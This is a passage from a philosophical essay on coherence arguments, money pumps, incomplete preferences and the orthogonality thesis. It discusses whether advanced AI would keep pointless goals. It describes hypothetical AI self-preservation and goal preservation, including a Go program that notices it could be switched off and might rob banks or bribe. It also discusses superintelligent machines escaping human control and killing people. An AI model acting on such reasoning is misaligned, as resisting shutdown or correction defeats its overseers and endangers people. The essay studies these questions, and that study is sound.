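In narrower settings, some proofs connect waste to utility. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) studies records of what a consumer bought and at what prices. Suppose someone pays $7 for four coffees, three on Monday at $2 each and one on Tuesday at $1. A trader who could buy one coffee at Monday's price and three at Tuesday's would spend $5, sell her the four coffees for $7, and make $2. The paper proves that a set of purchases offers no such profit exactly when some utility function, with money spent counted as a cost, fits all of them. This links money pumps to utility,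 but it applies only to priced goods and includes no lotteries, so it doesn't establish the axioms for agents in general.

Without a general theorem, the case for the first step depends on a separate money pump for each axiom. The composer's wasted day is good evidence against cycles, but transitivity requires more than having no cycles. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no view on how A compares with C violates transitivity without having a cycle to exploit. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence all assume completeness.

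For independence, Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but would take a 45 per cent chance of $5 million over a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that leaves the person with nothing half the time, so no utility function allows both choices. Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to the $1 million option. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to set it to the $5 million gamble. If she wins the toss, she faces the first pair and pays another penny to set it back. If she loses, she gets nothing and has still paid the first penny.

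She could avoid paying twice by sticking to the plan she made before the toss. Edward McClennen defended this policy, which he called resolute choice, in a 1990 book. It requires her to keep the gamble after winning the toss, although she would now prefer the certain million. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that agents satisfy independence if they always carry out their plans and decide by looking only at what can still happen. A resolute agent meets the first condition but not the second. An able agent could therefore escape this money pump either by changing its preferences or by becoming better at keeping to its plans.

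Bales found no money pump for continuity. Suppose the composer spends ten minutes every morning checking the gas taps, which removes a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal fire. She would spend the same ten minutes to remove any chance of a fire, however small. This violates continuity, and most people would think it excessive. But her ten minutes make the house slightly safer, so she is not accepting a guaranteed loss.

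### Options that an agent leaves unranked

Completeness matters most, because the other arguments depend on it. The mathematician Robert Aumann, quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. An agent can choose between two things without ranking them, so completeness isn't trivially true just because an agent that has to choose will always end up with one of them. The composer would be choosing without a ranking if a small prize for carpentry left her no more decided between carpentry and chess problems. Thornley calls this lack of a ranking a preferential gap.

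Suppose a patron offers to support her. Option A is twelve months' funding to write a novel, A-minus is eleven months' funding to write it, and B is twelve months' funding to compose chess problems. She prefers A to A-minus, but can't rank B against either of them. She starts with A. The patron offers to exchange it for B, and since she doesn't prefer A to B, she may agree. He then offers to exchange B for A-minus, and since she doesn't prefer B to A-minus, she may agree again. She would then have lost a month of funding for her novel and gained nothing in return.

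Thornley, who takes the structure of this case from the philosopher Ruth Chang, observes that she can avoid the loss. During her day of switching, she strictly preferred each new activity to the one before, but here she could refuse either exchange without acting against any preference. She will always avoid the loss if she never chooses an option that she likes strictly less than one she has already turned down. After giving up A, she therefore refuses A-minus and keeps B. This rule doesn't require her to decide whether B is better than A-minus. If she had started with B and never had the chance of A, she could have accepted A-minus.

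Thornley also proves that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can work out what she would do about them. Suppose she turns down A and later has to choose between B and C. The rule could make her act against her preferences only if it excluded B for being worse than A and left her with C, which is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that giving up A could only get her something worse, and kept A.

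One objection is that the rule makes choices depend on the past. Two composers with identical preferences might both have to choose between B and A-minus, and the rule would stop only the one who once had A from taking A-minus. Someone who thinks that rational agents consider only what is still possible will find this strange, but neither composer is worse off for it. The rule requires a good memory and some foresight, which a more able agent is likely to have. Ability could therefore make it safer to leave things unranked, which would give an agent less reason to complete its ranking.

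*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that the philosopher Petersen has developed this reply into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. It also notes that many decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could fill in the gaps without contradicting the comparisons the agent already makes. The composer meets this requirement in the patron's case, since B could be ranked above A, below A-minus or between them. On the day of switching she doesn't, because her preferences form a cycle and no ranking can contain one.

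The composer has a better reason to fill in some of the gaps in her preferences when chance is involved. We can describe incomplete preferences with several utility functions, where the agent prefers an option only if it scores higher on every function. Suppose she has one function for literature and another for chess, and her current plan scores 5 on both. A coin toss tomorrow will decide whether she is offered an option that scores 9 for literature and 4 for chess, or one that scores 4 and 9. She can't rank either offer against her plan, so she might refuse whichever one arrives. But if she commits today to accepting either, she can expect an average of 6.5 on both, which she prefers to her current plan. An agent that makes many commitments like this would trade literature for chess at increasingly consistent rates, and might eventually act as though it had a complete ranking.

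Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is to predict an AI's behaviour, although he doesn't develop the point. He uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, and an agent that follows Thornley's rule reliably chooses B over A-minus after turning down A. Thornley asks whether the agent's preferences themselves have gaps.

Gaps also make consistency hard to measure. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting preferences, including those that companies use to train AI systems, because people must pick one of two options and can't say that they find them incomparable. Forced choices can make a rational person look inconsistent. The composer might pick B over A on Monday, A-minus over B on Tuesday, and then A over A-minus on Wednesday because she prefers it. Her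 recorded choices would form a cycle even though her preferences don't. Researchers who look for cycles in people or language models have to allow for this.

### Noticing and repairing inconsistency

Ability should help most with noticing conflicts. With three activities, the composer would probably spot the cycle quickly. With 1,000 activities, there are 499,500 pairs to compare and about 166 million sets of three that could contain a cycle. A computer could quickly search a completed table of comparisons, but filling in the table may require predicting each option's effects in detail. Bales cites research concluding that maximising expected utility becomes computationally intractable when an agent describes the world finely enough.

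Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He suggests that a powerful machine would still look coherent to humans, since we wouldn't be clever enough to see its remaining mistakes. This may be right, but a machine that looks coherent to us could still waste half its time by its own standards, in ways too complicated for us to follow. *AI prediction case study 5* makes a more basic criticism, that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser. It adds that Omohundro himself expects real agents to be only approximately rational.

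An agent that notices an inconsistency may also have reasons to leave it alone. Bales imagines an AI with the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A that is designing its successor. To remove the cycle, it has to drop one of its own preferences, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then spend resources on getting A instead of C, which the original AI considers worse than wasting them because it prefers C. In a note to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) likewise says it isn't clear whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

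If the composer removes her cycle by training herself to prefer chess to letters, she will compose on mornings when her present self would rather write to her friends. She could instead allow herself one switch a day. She would sometimes have to refuse an activity that she strictly prefers, which Thornley's rule never requires, but she would lose at most ten minutes and keep all three of her cyclic preferences. An able agent might well choose a simple limit like this over making her preferences consistent.

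Repairing inconsistent preferences also brings smaller benefits than the money pump suggests. Bales notes that an exploiter must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to offer. A fraudster who wanted the composer's money would find it easier to lie to her. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when every member is consistent. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face strong competition and still use majority votes, so presumably the cycles do them little harm or voting has advantages that make up for it. Bales offers the example only as suggestive evidence. A company can't rewrite its directors' preferences, whereas Omohundro's argument is about machines that can rewrite their own.

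The strongest reply to Bales is that many losses happen without an exploiter. The composer lost her day without anyone trying to cheat her, and the hospital administrator could have saved more lives with the same budget. Bales allows that ordinary events can lead an agent into a losing series of choices, but this gives the agent reason to correct only the inconsistencies it is likely to encounter. He concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will bring advanced AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk, but probably won't make it do so fully.

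### Whether coherence predicts any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that even if able agents do become coherent, we can infer little from this about what they will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales illustrates the point with an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Although the agent looks like the victim of a money pump, it might value a banana most at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got what it wanted each time.

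The composer's wasted day can be explained in the same way. If the exact sequence of 60 switches she made has a utility of 1 and every other way of spending the day has a utility of 0, then she spent the day as well as she could have. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to whole histories of actions. We would reject this explanation because of what we know about people, which isn't part of the axioms.

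The researcher Katja Grace accepts Shah's observation but thinks people draw too much from it. She argues that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible, and that an explanation that makes an agent's behaviour coherent may still be false. Grace imagines an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. The program might have wanted this exact series of deals, but if it wants the user to have a good membership and save money, it has failed by its own standards and has a reason to change.

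Grace expects that such changes usually leave an agent close to where it started. Suppose a creature treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones. It is more likely to settle on a value of twelve than to become passionate about one particular sequence of trades. Settling on twelve would let it waste less and pursue its existing goals more effectively. But a creature that consistently values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has an odd taste but no inconsistency to correct.

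This seems a good answer to Shah as long as the agent has preferences that exist apart from its behaviour. Grace admits that it isn't obvious what these would be in a machine, and compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree on where to go. We expect only the second couple to drive away once they agree. To make a similar prediction about an AI system, researchers would need to know what is going on inside it or assume something about what it cares about.

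johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, takes the second approach and assigns value only to the state of the world at a final moment. Some behaviour then fits no utility function worth the name. Imagine a robot that can move freely between three rooms until a clock stops, but always stays in the room where it starts. If staying is the best it can do from every room, each room must be at least as good as the other two, so it must value all three equally and have no preference about where it ends up. Likewise, if only the pages that the composer has finished by evening count, her 60 switches are a waste on any utility function that favours finishing some. The added assumption about what she values makes this verdict possible. Bales draws a similar lesson, and wonders whether knowing roughly what an AI wants would tell us more than knowing that it maximises expected utility.

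Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, but she notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. That is weaker evidence about machines than it may seem, because the pressure depends on how hard it is for an agent to change, and people have never been able to edit their own preferences directly.

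## The orthogonality thesis and pointless goals

A perfectly coherent machine could still care only about titanium cubes, however strong the pressure towards coherence is. Many people accept this about a simple machine but not about a brilliant one. They expect that anything clever enough to cover a planet with cube factories would eventually ask why it was making cubes, see that the goal was silly, and find something better to do. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that the orthogonality thesis is meant to answer this intuition.

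Bostrom thinks people's expectations go wrong because they know only human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill may seem very different to us, but their brains are nearly identical, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suspect that people call a goal reasonable only if they can imagine a sane human having it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) They ask the reader to imagine pleading with a machine that is about to turn her into paperclips. If the machine is doing this because of an arithmetical error, she could point out the error. If its goal is simply to make paperclips, she has to convince it that sparing her would eventually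 produce more of them.

The paperclip maximiser is the best-known example of an agent with a pointless goal, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* defines it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, counting each one for as long as it lasts. "Paperclip" stands for any arrangement of matter that would seem worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies.

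### What the thesis claims

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His examples include an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi for ever. The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system might lack the processing power to connect a set of goals to its decisions.

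Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concludes from such exceptions that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". It is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be less efficient could have become intelligent. An agent also couldn't function well if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material or checking the goal took twenty years. He therefore excludes goals that are too complex to be feasible and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also drops the lower levels of intelligence, since one can always make an agent stupider. His restricted thesis is that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

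Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, an agent that pursues paperclips is possible, because an agent could work out how to make them. In the strong form, this agent needs no special defect or complication, and the only difficulty it faces is making the paperclips. Neither form covers goals that no agent could work towards, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

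Only the strong form contradicts the intuition about clever machines. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could keep making paperclips only because a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are. The blind spot would presumably limit its intelligence in other ways too, so the strong form would be false. The weak form could still be true, since a mind with a blind spot is possible.

Miller and colleagues use "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction. Their weak thesis is that, for more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal, there is some environment in which an agent can have both. Their strong thesis is that the pairing is possible in every environment. They reject the strong thesis because an agent among powerful rivals might have reason to change its goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes the more cautious claim that training a system to be very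 good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare, or about anything else in particular.

### The argument from payment

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the thesis with titanium cubes, and Yudkowsky's earlier article uses paperclips. The argument is the same in both:

1. If someone offered a capable agent enough money for each cube, the agent could work out how to make a great many.
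2. To do so, it would predict how many cubes each plan would produce and search for a plan with a high number. The payment gives it a motive but does none of this work.
3. Some other possible mind makes the same calculation and acts on the result directly, without payment.
4. That mind would be as good as the paid agent at making cubes, and at whatever science and planning the cubes require.
5. So it need not be any less intelligent, although cubes are its final end.

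In the paperclip version, aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. Suppose they made the chess composer the same offer for cubes. She would read about metallurgy, hire engineers and compare factory designs. She would also keep eating, since she couldn't make cubes if she starved. Even if she found the cubes tedious, she could estimate a factory's output just as well.

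Yudkowsky argues that a mind that cared only about cubes would still study electromagnetism if this led to more cubes. He is replying to a possible objection to the fourth step, that such a mind would have no curiosity and so would make a poor scientist. Anyone who can see that curiosity would help it make more cubes has found a better plan for making them, and a sufficiently able machine could find the same plan.

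Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* answers a related worry, that a machine that wanted resources for their own sake would always outdo one that wanted them only for paperclips. ("Terminal" means final.) Any ambitious plan is already a long chain of steps that mustn't undermine one another. To gather matter from other stars, the machine has to build probes, so it has to collect materials, and for that it may have to lay rails for a cart of titanium. Nearly all the thinking goes into making these steps work, and it makes very little difference to laying the rails whether the titanium will end up in a hoard or in paperclips.

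Armstrong gives two further arguments for the same conclusion. The first is that a person with a gun to her head will put great effort into filling in forms or opening doors if the gunman tells her to, and the gun doesn't change her intelligence. A single program could combine both roles, with a simple part that checks whether cubes are appearing and threatens to erase the clever part if they aren't. The second argument imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about what would happen. We could connect it to a much less able AI whose goal was to make cubes. The AI would use the Oracle to predict the result of each possible action and choose the one that produced the most cubes. Together they would pursue cubes with superhuman skill. Armstrong infers that anyone who rejects the thesis must think such Oracles are impossible.

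These combinations are good evidence that intelligence can serve any target, but weaker evidence that an intelligent being could want the target for its own sake. The person at gunpoint wants to stay alive, and the forms are only a means. Armstrong can attribute the goal to the whole system because, on his informal definition, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. A critic who thinks that having an end involves valuing it could accept his account of the combined system's behaviour and still deny that cubes are its final end.

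### Boredom and arbitrariness

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* that boredom is a product of human biology and ancestry. In their view, a machine wouldn't get bored by default, and if it did, different things would bore it. They are replying to the many people who suppose that a machine would eventually tire of cubes.

Boredom is useful because someone who never tires of her first method may not discover a better one. But this would give the machine a reason only to look for new ways of making cubes. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly regard curiosity as a rough substitute for calculating what new information is worth, and think a sufficiently able machine could do the calculation instead.

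They also compare two machines that a human might call defective. One keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments, and the other wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. The overconfident machine has a reason to change, since accurate predictions help with almost any goal. When the baker examines its goal, it finds that wanting giant cheesecakes helps produce them, which is what it wants. If we asked why it was trapped in such a silly preference, it could ask the same about our love for our families.

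The machine could likewise call human ends arbitrary, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't conclude that human values are a matter of whim. They compare caring about goodness to having a sense of humour. An alien could learn to predict exactly which jokes people laugh at without finding any of them funny. Similarly, a cube machine could do very well in an ethics exam while caring only about cubes.

Their dialogue features two birds whose species feels that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One bird suggests that rich aliens would surely spare a tiny fraction of their wealth to correct their nests. The other replies that this assumes the aliens care at least a little, and that a low cost gives them no reason to do it if they don't care at all.

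This is a good answer to someone who expects the machine to change its mind, but it leaves open whether the machine is making a mistake. Parfit could agree that no argument would change the machine's preference and still think it irrational to prefer cubes to the relief of agony. Yudkowsky accepts that the thesis doesn't settle this. In his view, the machine doesn't evaluate which goals are justified, so we can't find out which are by watching what it does.

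### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that an agent can understand all the reasons against making cubes and remain unmoved. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this contradicts the philosophical view that knowing what is right necessarily motivates an agent to do it. Someone who holds that view can say the machine doesn't truly understand goodness, however well it does in exams. Yudkowsky thinks this changes only what we call the machine. It could still predict very accurately what people say about ethics, and build structures around stars to collect their energy.

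Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone would support Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom doesn't need to assume it. He describes several ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs made it want. It might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or its workings might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom says the thesis could hold even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, provided that an agent can plan superbly without the faculty for grasping them.

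Bostrom leaves insight into value out of his definition of intelligence, since skill at planning would be enough to make a machine powerful. This makes his version of the thesis hard to refute, but it also addresses less of the original intuition that a clever machine would see that cubes are pointless. People who have that intuition may be thinking of a kind of cleverness that includes insight into value.

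The third step of the argument also assumes that the machinery for calculating can work with a different goal. This is obvious for a program that takes its utility function as an input because, as Armstrong points out, one can replace the function and leave the rest alone. Neural networks and people have no separate utility function to replace. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis assumes an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas what a living thing learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

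However, the argument from payment requires only that some design combines great ability with wanting cubes for their own sake. Facts about how animals acquired their abilities don't rule out such a design. They are a better objection to the claim that no way of producing intelligence constrains the agent's goal, but Yudkowsky doesn't make that claim.

Armstrong starts his search for a suitable design with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal we connect to it. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines a similar agent whose task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve its goal. One difficulty is that AIXI pursues the signal itself, so a false reading from a cube counter is as good as a real cube. Yudkowsky himself says that AIXI-tl, a computable relative, can care only about its own sensory data and would be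 hard to adapt to wanting diamonds out in the world. AIXI is therefore a better model of an agent that seeks high readings than of one that seeks cubes.

### Possible, easy, likely and stable

We need to separate four questions about machines with pointless goals: whether such a machine is possible, how easy it would be to build, how likely it is, and whether it would keep its goal as it learned. Similarly, knowing that a gifted mathematician could spend ten years composing chess problems doesn't tell us how hard it would be to raise a child who did so, how many mathematicians do, or whether one who does will still be composing them next year.

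The argument from payment makes a good case that the cube machine is possible. A cruder argument relies on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 descriptions, so the claim that none of these minds wants cubes has that many chances to be false. Yudkowsky admits that one could argue the same way for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier copy of his article, compares the cruder argument to arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. The argument from payment is better because it gives a reason why wanting cubes, unlike getting sums wrong, needn't interfere with building things.

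Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is about how easily an agent can pursue a goal, not how easily an agent with that goal can be created. In the comments on his article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence in the thesis much too high. Yudkowsky was willing to count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, whereas Christiano had in mind an efficiency gap that shrinks to nothing as systems become more sophisticated. Christiano suggested that much of an agent's detailed activity might have to reflect its goal, which would mean slightly more work for agents with complicated goals. He therefore thought the thesis more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. The practical effect might be small, since he estimated that a project with a 5 per cent handicap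 would still have about a 48 per cent chance of outperforming an otherwise equal rival.

Defenders of the thesis accept that some goals are easier to give an agent than others. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI that counted sand than one with human-like values. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, now think that gradient descent, which trains an AI system through many small automatic adjustments, most readily produces preferences that are complex, weird and unintended. If they are right, developers might find it hard to make a machine that wanted only cubes.

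The chance that an AI will have a pointless goal depends on what its developers aim for and how well their methods work. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books aren't, because writers don't choose letters at random. Armstrong likewise expects designers to focus on a narrow range of goals, and thinks the thesis is useful mainly as a warning to them that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

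The terms used in this debate make it easy to confuse what is possible with what is likely. In statistics, "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated, and Bostrom's phrase "freely vary" can suggest that an agent's intelligence is no guide to its probable goals. Armstrong first says that agents "can exist" with almost any goal, then that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on goals. He calls the second claim a weaker thesis, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about the odds. He also begins with a list of brilliant scientists that includes the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and the bomber Ted Kaczynski. These cases show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good character, but only a representative sample could show whether the two are correlated. Much of his later argument is against the view that all superintelligent machines designed by humans would have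 one of a small set of goals, but that view could be false even if nine in ten of them did.

The same gap affects a common argument that AI threatens human survival. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends a version with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. These premises support the conclusion that such an AI could be disastrous, but not any particular estimate of how probable the disaster is.

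Armstrong confines his thesis to which agents can exist, setting aside whether a machine would keep its goal as it learned. Yudkowsky includes part of this question in the strong form of the thesis. He would count it as evidence against that form if agents with most goals had special difficulty continuing to pursue them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) moves too quickly from the claim that intelligence is compatible with any type of goal to the prediction, made with support from Hume, that an AGI will pursue its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless".

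Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must try to preserve its goals, and *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it need not. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the original intuition without settling that dispute. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they argue that a machine will correct whatever it currently regards as a flaw, so one that doesn't care about human welfare is unlikely to start. They also think that small accidents in a machine's early thinking could greatly change what it ends up wanting. A machine might therefore lose interest in cubes as it became more intelligent, but adopt another goal that humans would find just as pointless.

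## Arguments that greater intelligence would change or dissolve a goal

Suppose someone builds the cube machine and it reads all of human philosophy, revises its understanding of physics and rewrites its own code. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect it to give up cubes for something better. Others expect its goals to keep changing without improving, or think it would stop pursuing anything in the outside world. They all have to answer a short argument that it would keep pursuing cubes.

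### Why an agent might keep its goal

The machine that bakes giant cheesecakes had a reason to keep its goal, because having that goal helped it produce more cheesecakes. Häggström applies the same reasoning to a machine that wants only paperclips and considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would still judge the new goal by the number of paperclips that would result, so it will nearly always keep the goal it has. Omohundro and Bostrom conclude that protecting one's final goal is a useful means to almost any final goal. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument and rejects it. As he states it, the argument is that only a higher goal could justify changing a final goal, and by definition no goal is higher than a final one.

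Häggström imagines one exception, in which a stronger AI kidnaps the machine, reads its code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the machine obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine obeys, because that leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that it might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

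*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that giving up a goal is not a failure of instrumental rationality. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it. This seems right about goals that simply lapse. If the chess composer wakes up with no interest in chess, she isn't irrational for ignoring her board. But a machine that spends an afternoon removing its interest in cubes still wants cubes while it works, and its work will lead to fewer of them.

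The argument for goal preservation is therefore strongest for deliberate changes. A goal could still drift by accident, although an agent that foresaw the drift would have a reason to prevent it. The argument also assumes that the agent's present goal is clear enough to judge changes by and that nothing else could motivate the agent. Most arguments that goals would change dispute one of these assumptions.

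### Discovering what matters

Moral realists believe that some ends are better than others, whatever anyone happens to want. A realist can argue that the machine would give up cubes for a better end:

1. There are truths about which ends are worth pursuing.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that discovers them is moved to act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, because philosophers dispute all three claims. He doubts it, but admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his case for goal preservation. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a brilliant machine couldn't rise above its narrow interest in paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did so was never a pure paperclip maximiser, and its real goal must have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. He now concedes that this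 reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent mind can have a stable desire for nothing but paperclips, which the realist denies.

The best support for the second premise is a comparison with mathematics. The machine has to know calculus to cover a planet with factories, and it can work out much of calculus by thinking. If it can discover truths about numbers, it seems odd that it should miss only the truths about value. The human case also gives the premise some support, since evolution shaped human minds for survival and reproduction, but people have also used them for moral philosophy.

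But the machine has reasons to get its mathematics right that don't carry over to ethics. Its factories will fall down if it makes mistakes in calculus, and it will contradict itself if it believes in married bachelors. Wanting cubes has neither result. Reflection may make its aims more consistent, but Street's coherent eccentrics suggest that many sets of aims are consistent, and a mind that starts out wanting cubes may settle on one that includes them. The realist has to say that reasoning can also give a thinker new insight into what is valuable. Perhaps it can, but clever philosophers who have spent decades studying what is valuable still disagree far more than mathematicians do about calculus.

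One difficulty for the third premise is that the machine might not care about what it discovers. Häggström imagines a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. If it discovered that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or leave less pleasure in the world, it might reply that it cares about Go. A realist can say that real moral truths, unlike these two facts, would motivate anyone who understood them. Bostrom's replies to that view also apply here, including that a stronger desire might override this motivation.

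If all three premises are true, greater intelligence leads to better ends, though not necessarily better for humans. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about what would follow if morality required as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best design for that, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave us the Milky Way.

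In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) hopes for better ends without relying on independent moral truths. He starts from the observation that most goals are vague. A machine meant to maximise paperclips has to decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether anything counts once there is no paper left to clip. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to work out part of its final goal for itself.

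It is hard to see how a machine could improve its own final goal. If it has a standard for improving the goal, that standard seems to be its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, and his solution is for the machine to look for the interpretation of its goal that best fits its other aims and beliefs. He thinks this kind of coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to count as a goal. People seem to do something similar when they try to find out what they really want.

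Petersen then argues that looking for coherence leads to ethics. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves must carry out, so it wants them to share its goals. A program that can copy itself has no sharp boundary between a future self, a copy and a descendant, and must treat them all as partners in one project. But the machine is also a successor of its designers, so their goals bear on what its own goal is, and they wanted paperclips that people could use. The boundary between the designers and everyone else isn't sharp either. The machine therefore ends up looking for the most coherent combination of everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

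The weakest step in the argument is the one from successors back to designers. The machine wants its successors to want cubes because they will then make cubes, but it gets no extra cubes by serving the people who built it. The composer's parents may have raised her to be a lawyer, and in some sense her life continues their project, but that doesn't make law one of her ends. Petersen also concedes that his argument may not apply to a goal that programmers can specify completely, such as making objects of one alloy, shape and size. He estimates the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

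### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, look for a flaw in the argument that Häggström defends, that a superintelligent AI would be out of human control and could have any goal. They think it uses "intelligence" in two senses:

1. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, meaning abilities like a person's but much greater.
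2. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find means to a given goal.
3. An agent with general intelligence can reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.
4. So nobody has shown that a machine able to escape human control could have any goal whatever.

Müller and Cannon use a hypothetical Go program to answer the possible objection that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough on its own. As long as the program considers only moves on the board, it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it has to notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent to lose. That means stepping back from the game, as an adult does when she decides to let a child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this couldn't also see that some things matter more than winning at Go.

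Häggström answers that the machine could consider this but needn't believe it. It can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence keeps it from believing so. He then applies this to a claim on Müller and Cannon's list, that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim is false if the deaths don't reduce its wins.

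This explains why a machine might think about robbing banks but not revise its goal. But Häggström takes "utility" to mean utility for the machine. Someone who thinks the deaths are bad in themselves will say the machine has missed a truth. Who is right depends on whether such truths exist and whether they would motivate the machine, so distinguishing the two senses of "intelligence" doesn't resolve the dispute.

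Müller and Cannon also consider a machine that understands that its goal is wrong but has no motivation to act on this. They suggest that it may have no motivation at all, and question whether it would then be a threat. But a machine indifferent to morality could still be very keen on cubes, just as a person who doesn't care about football can care about chess.

Even if Müller and Cannon's argument succeeds, it doesn't imply that a smarter machine would adopt better ends, or any particular ends. It only removes one reason to expect a very powerful machine to keep a pointless goal. They think a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was the best outcome, and that highly capable machines with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage.

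### Asking whether the goal is justified

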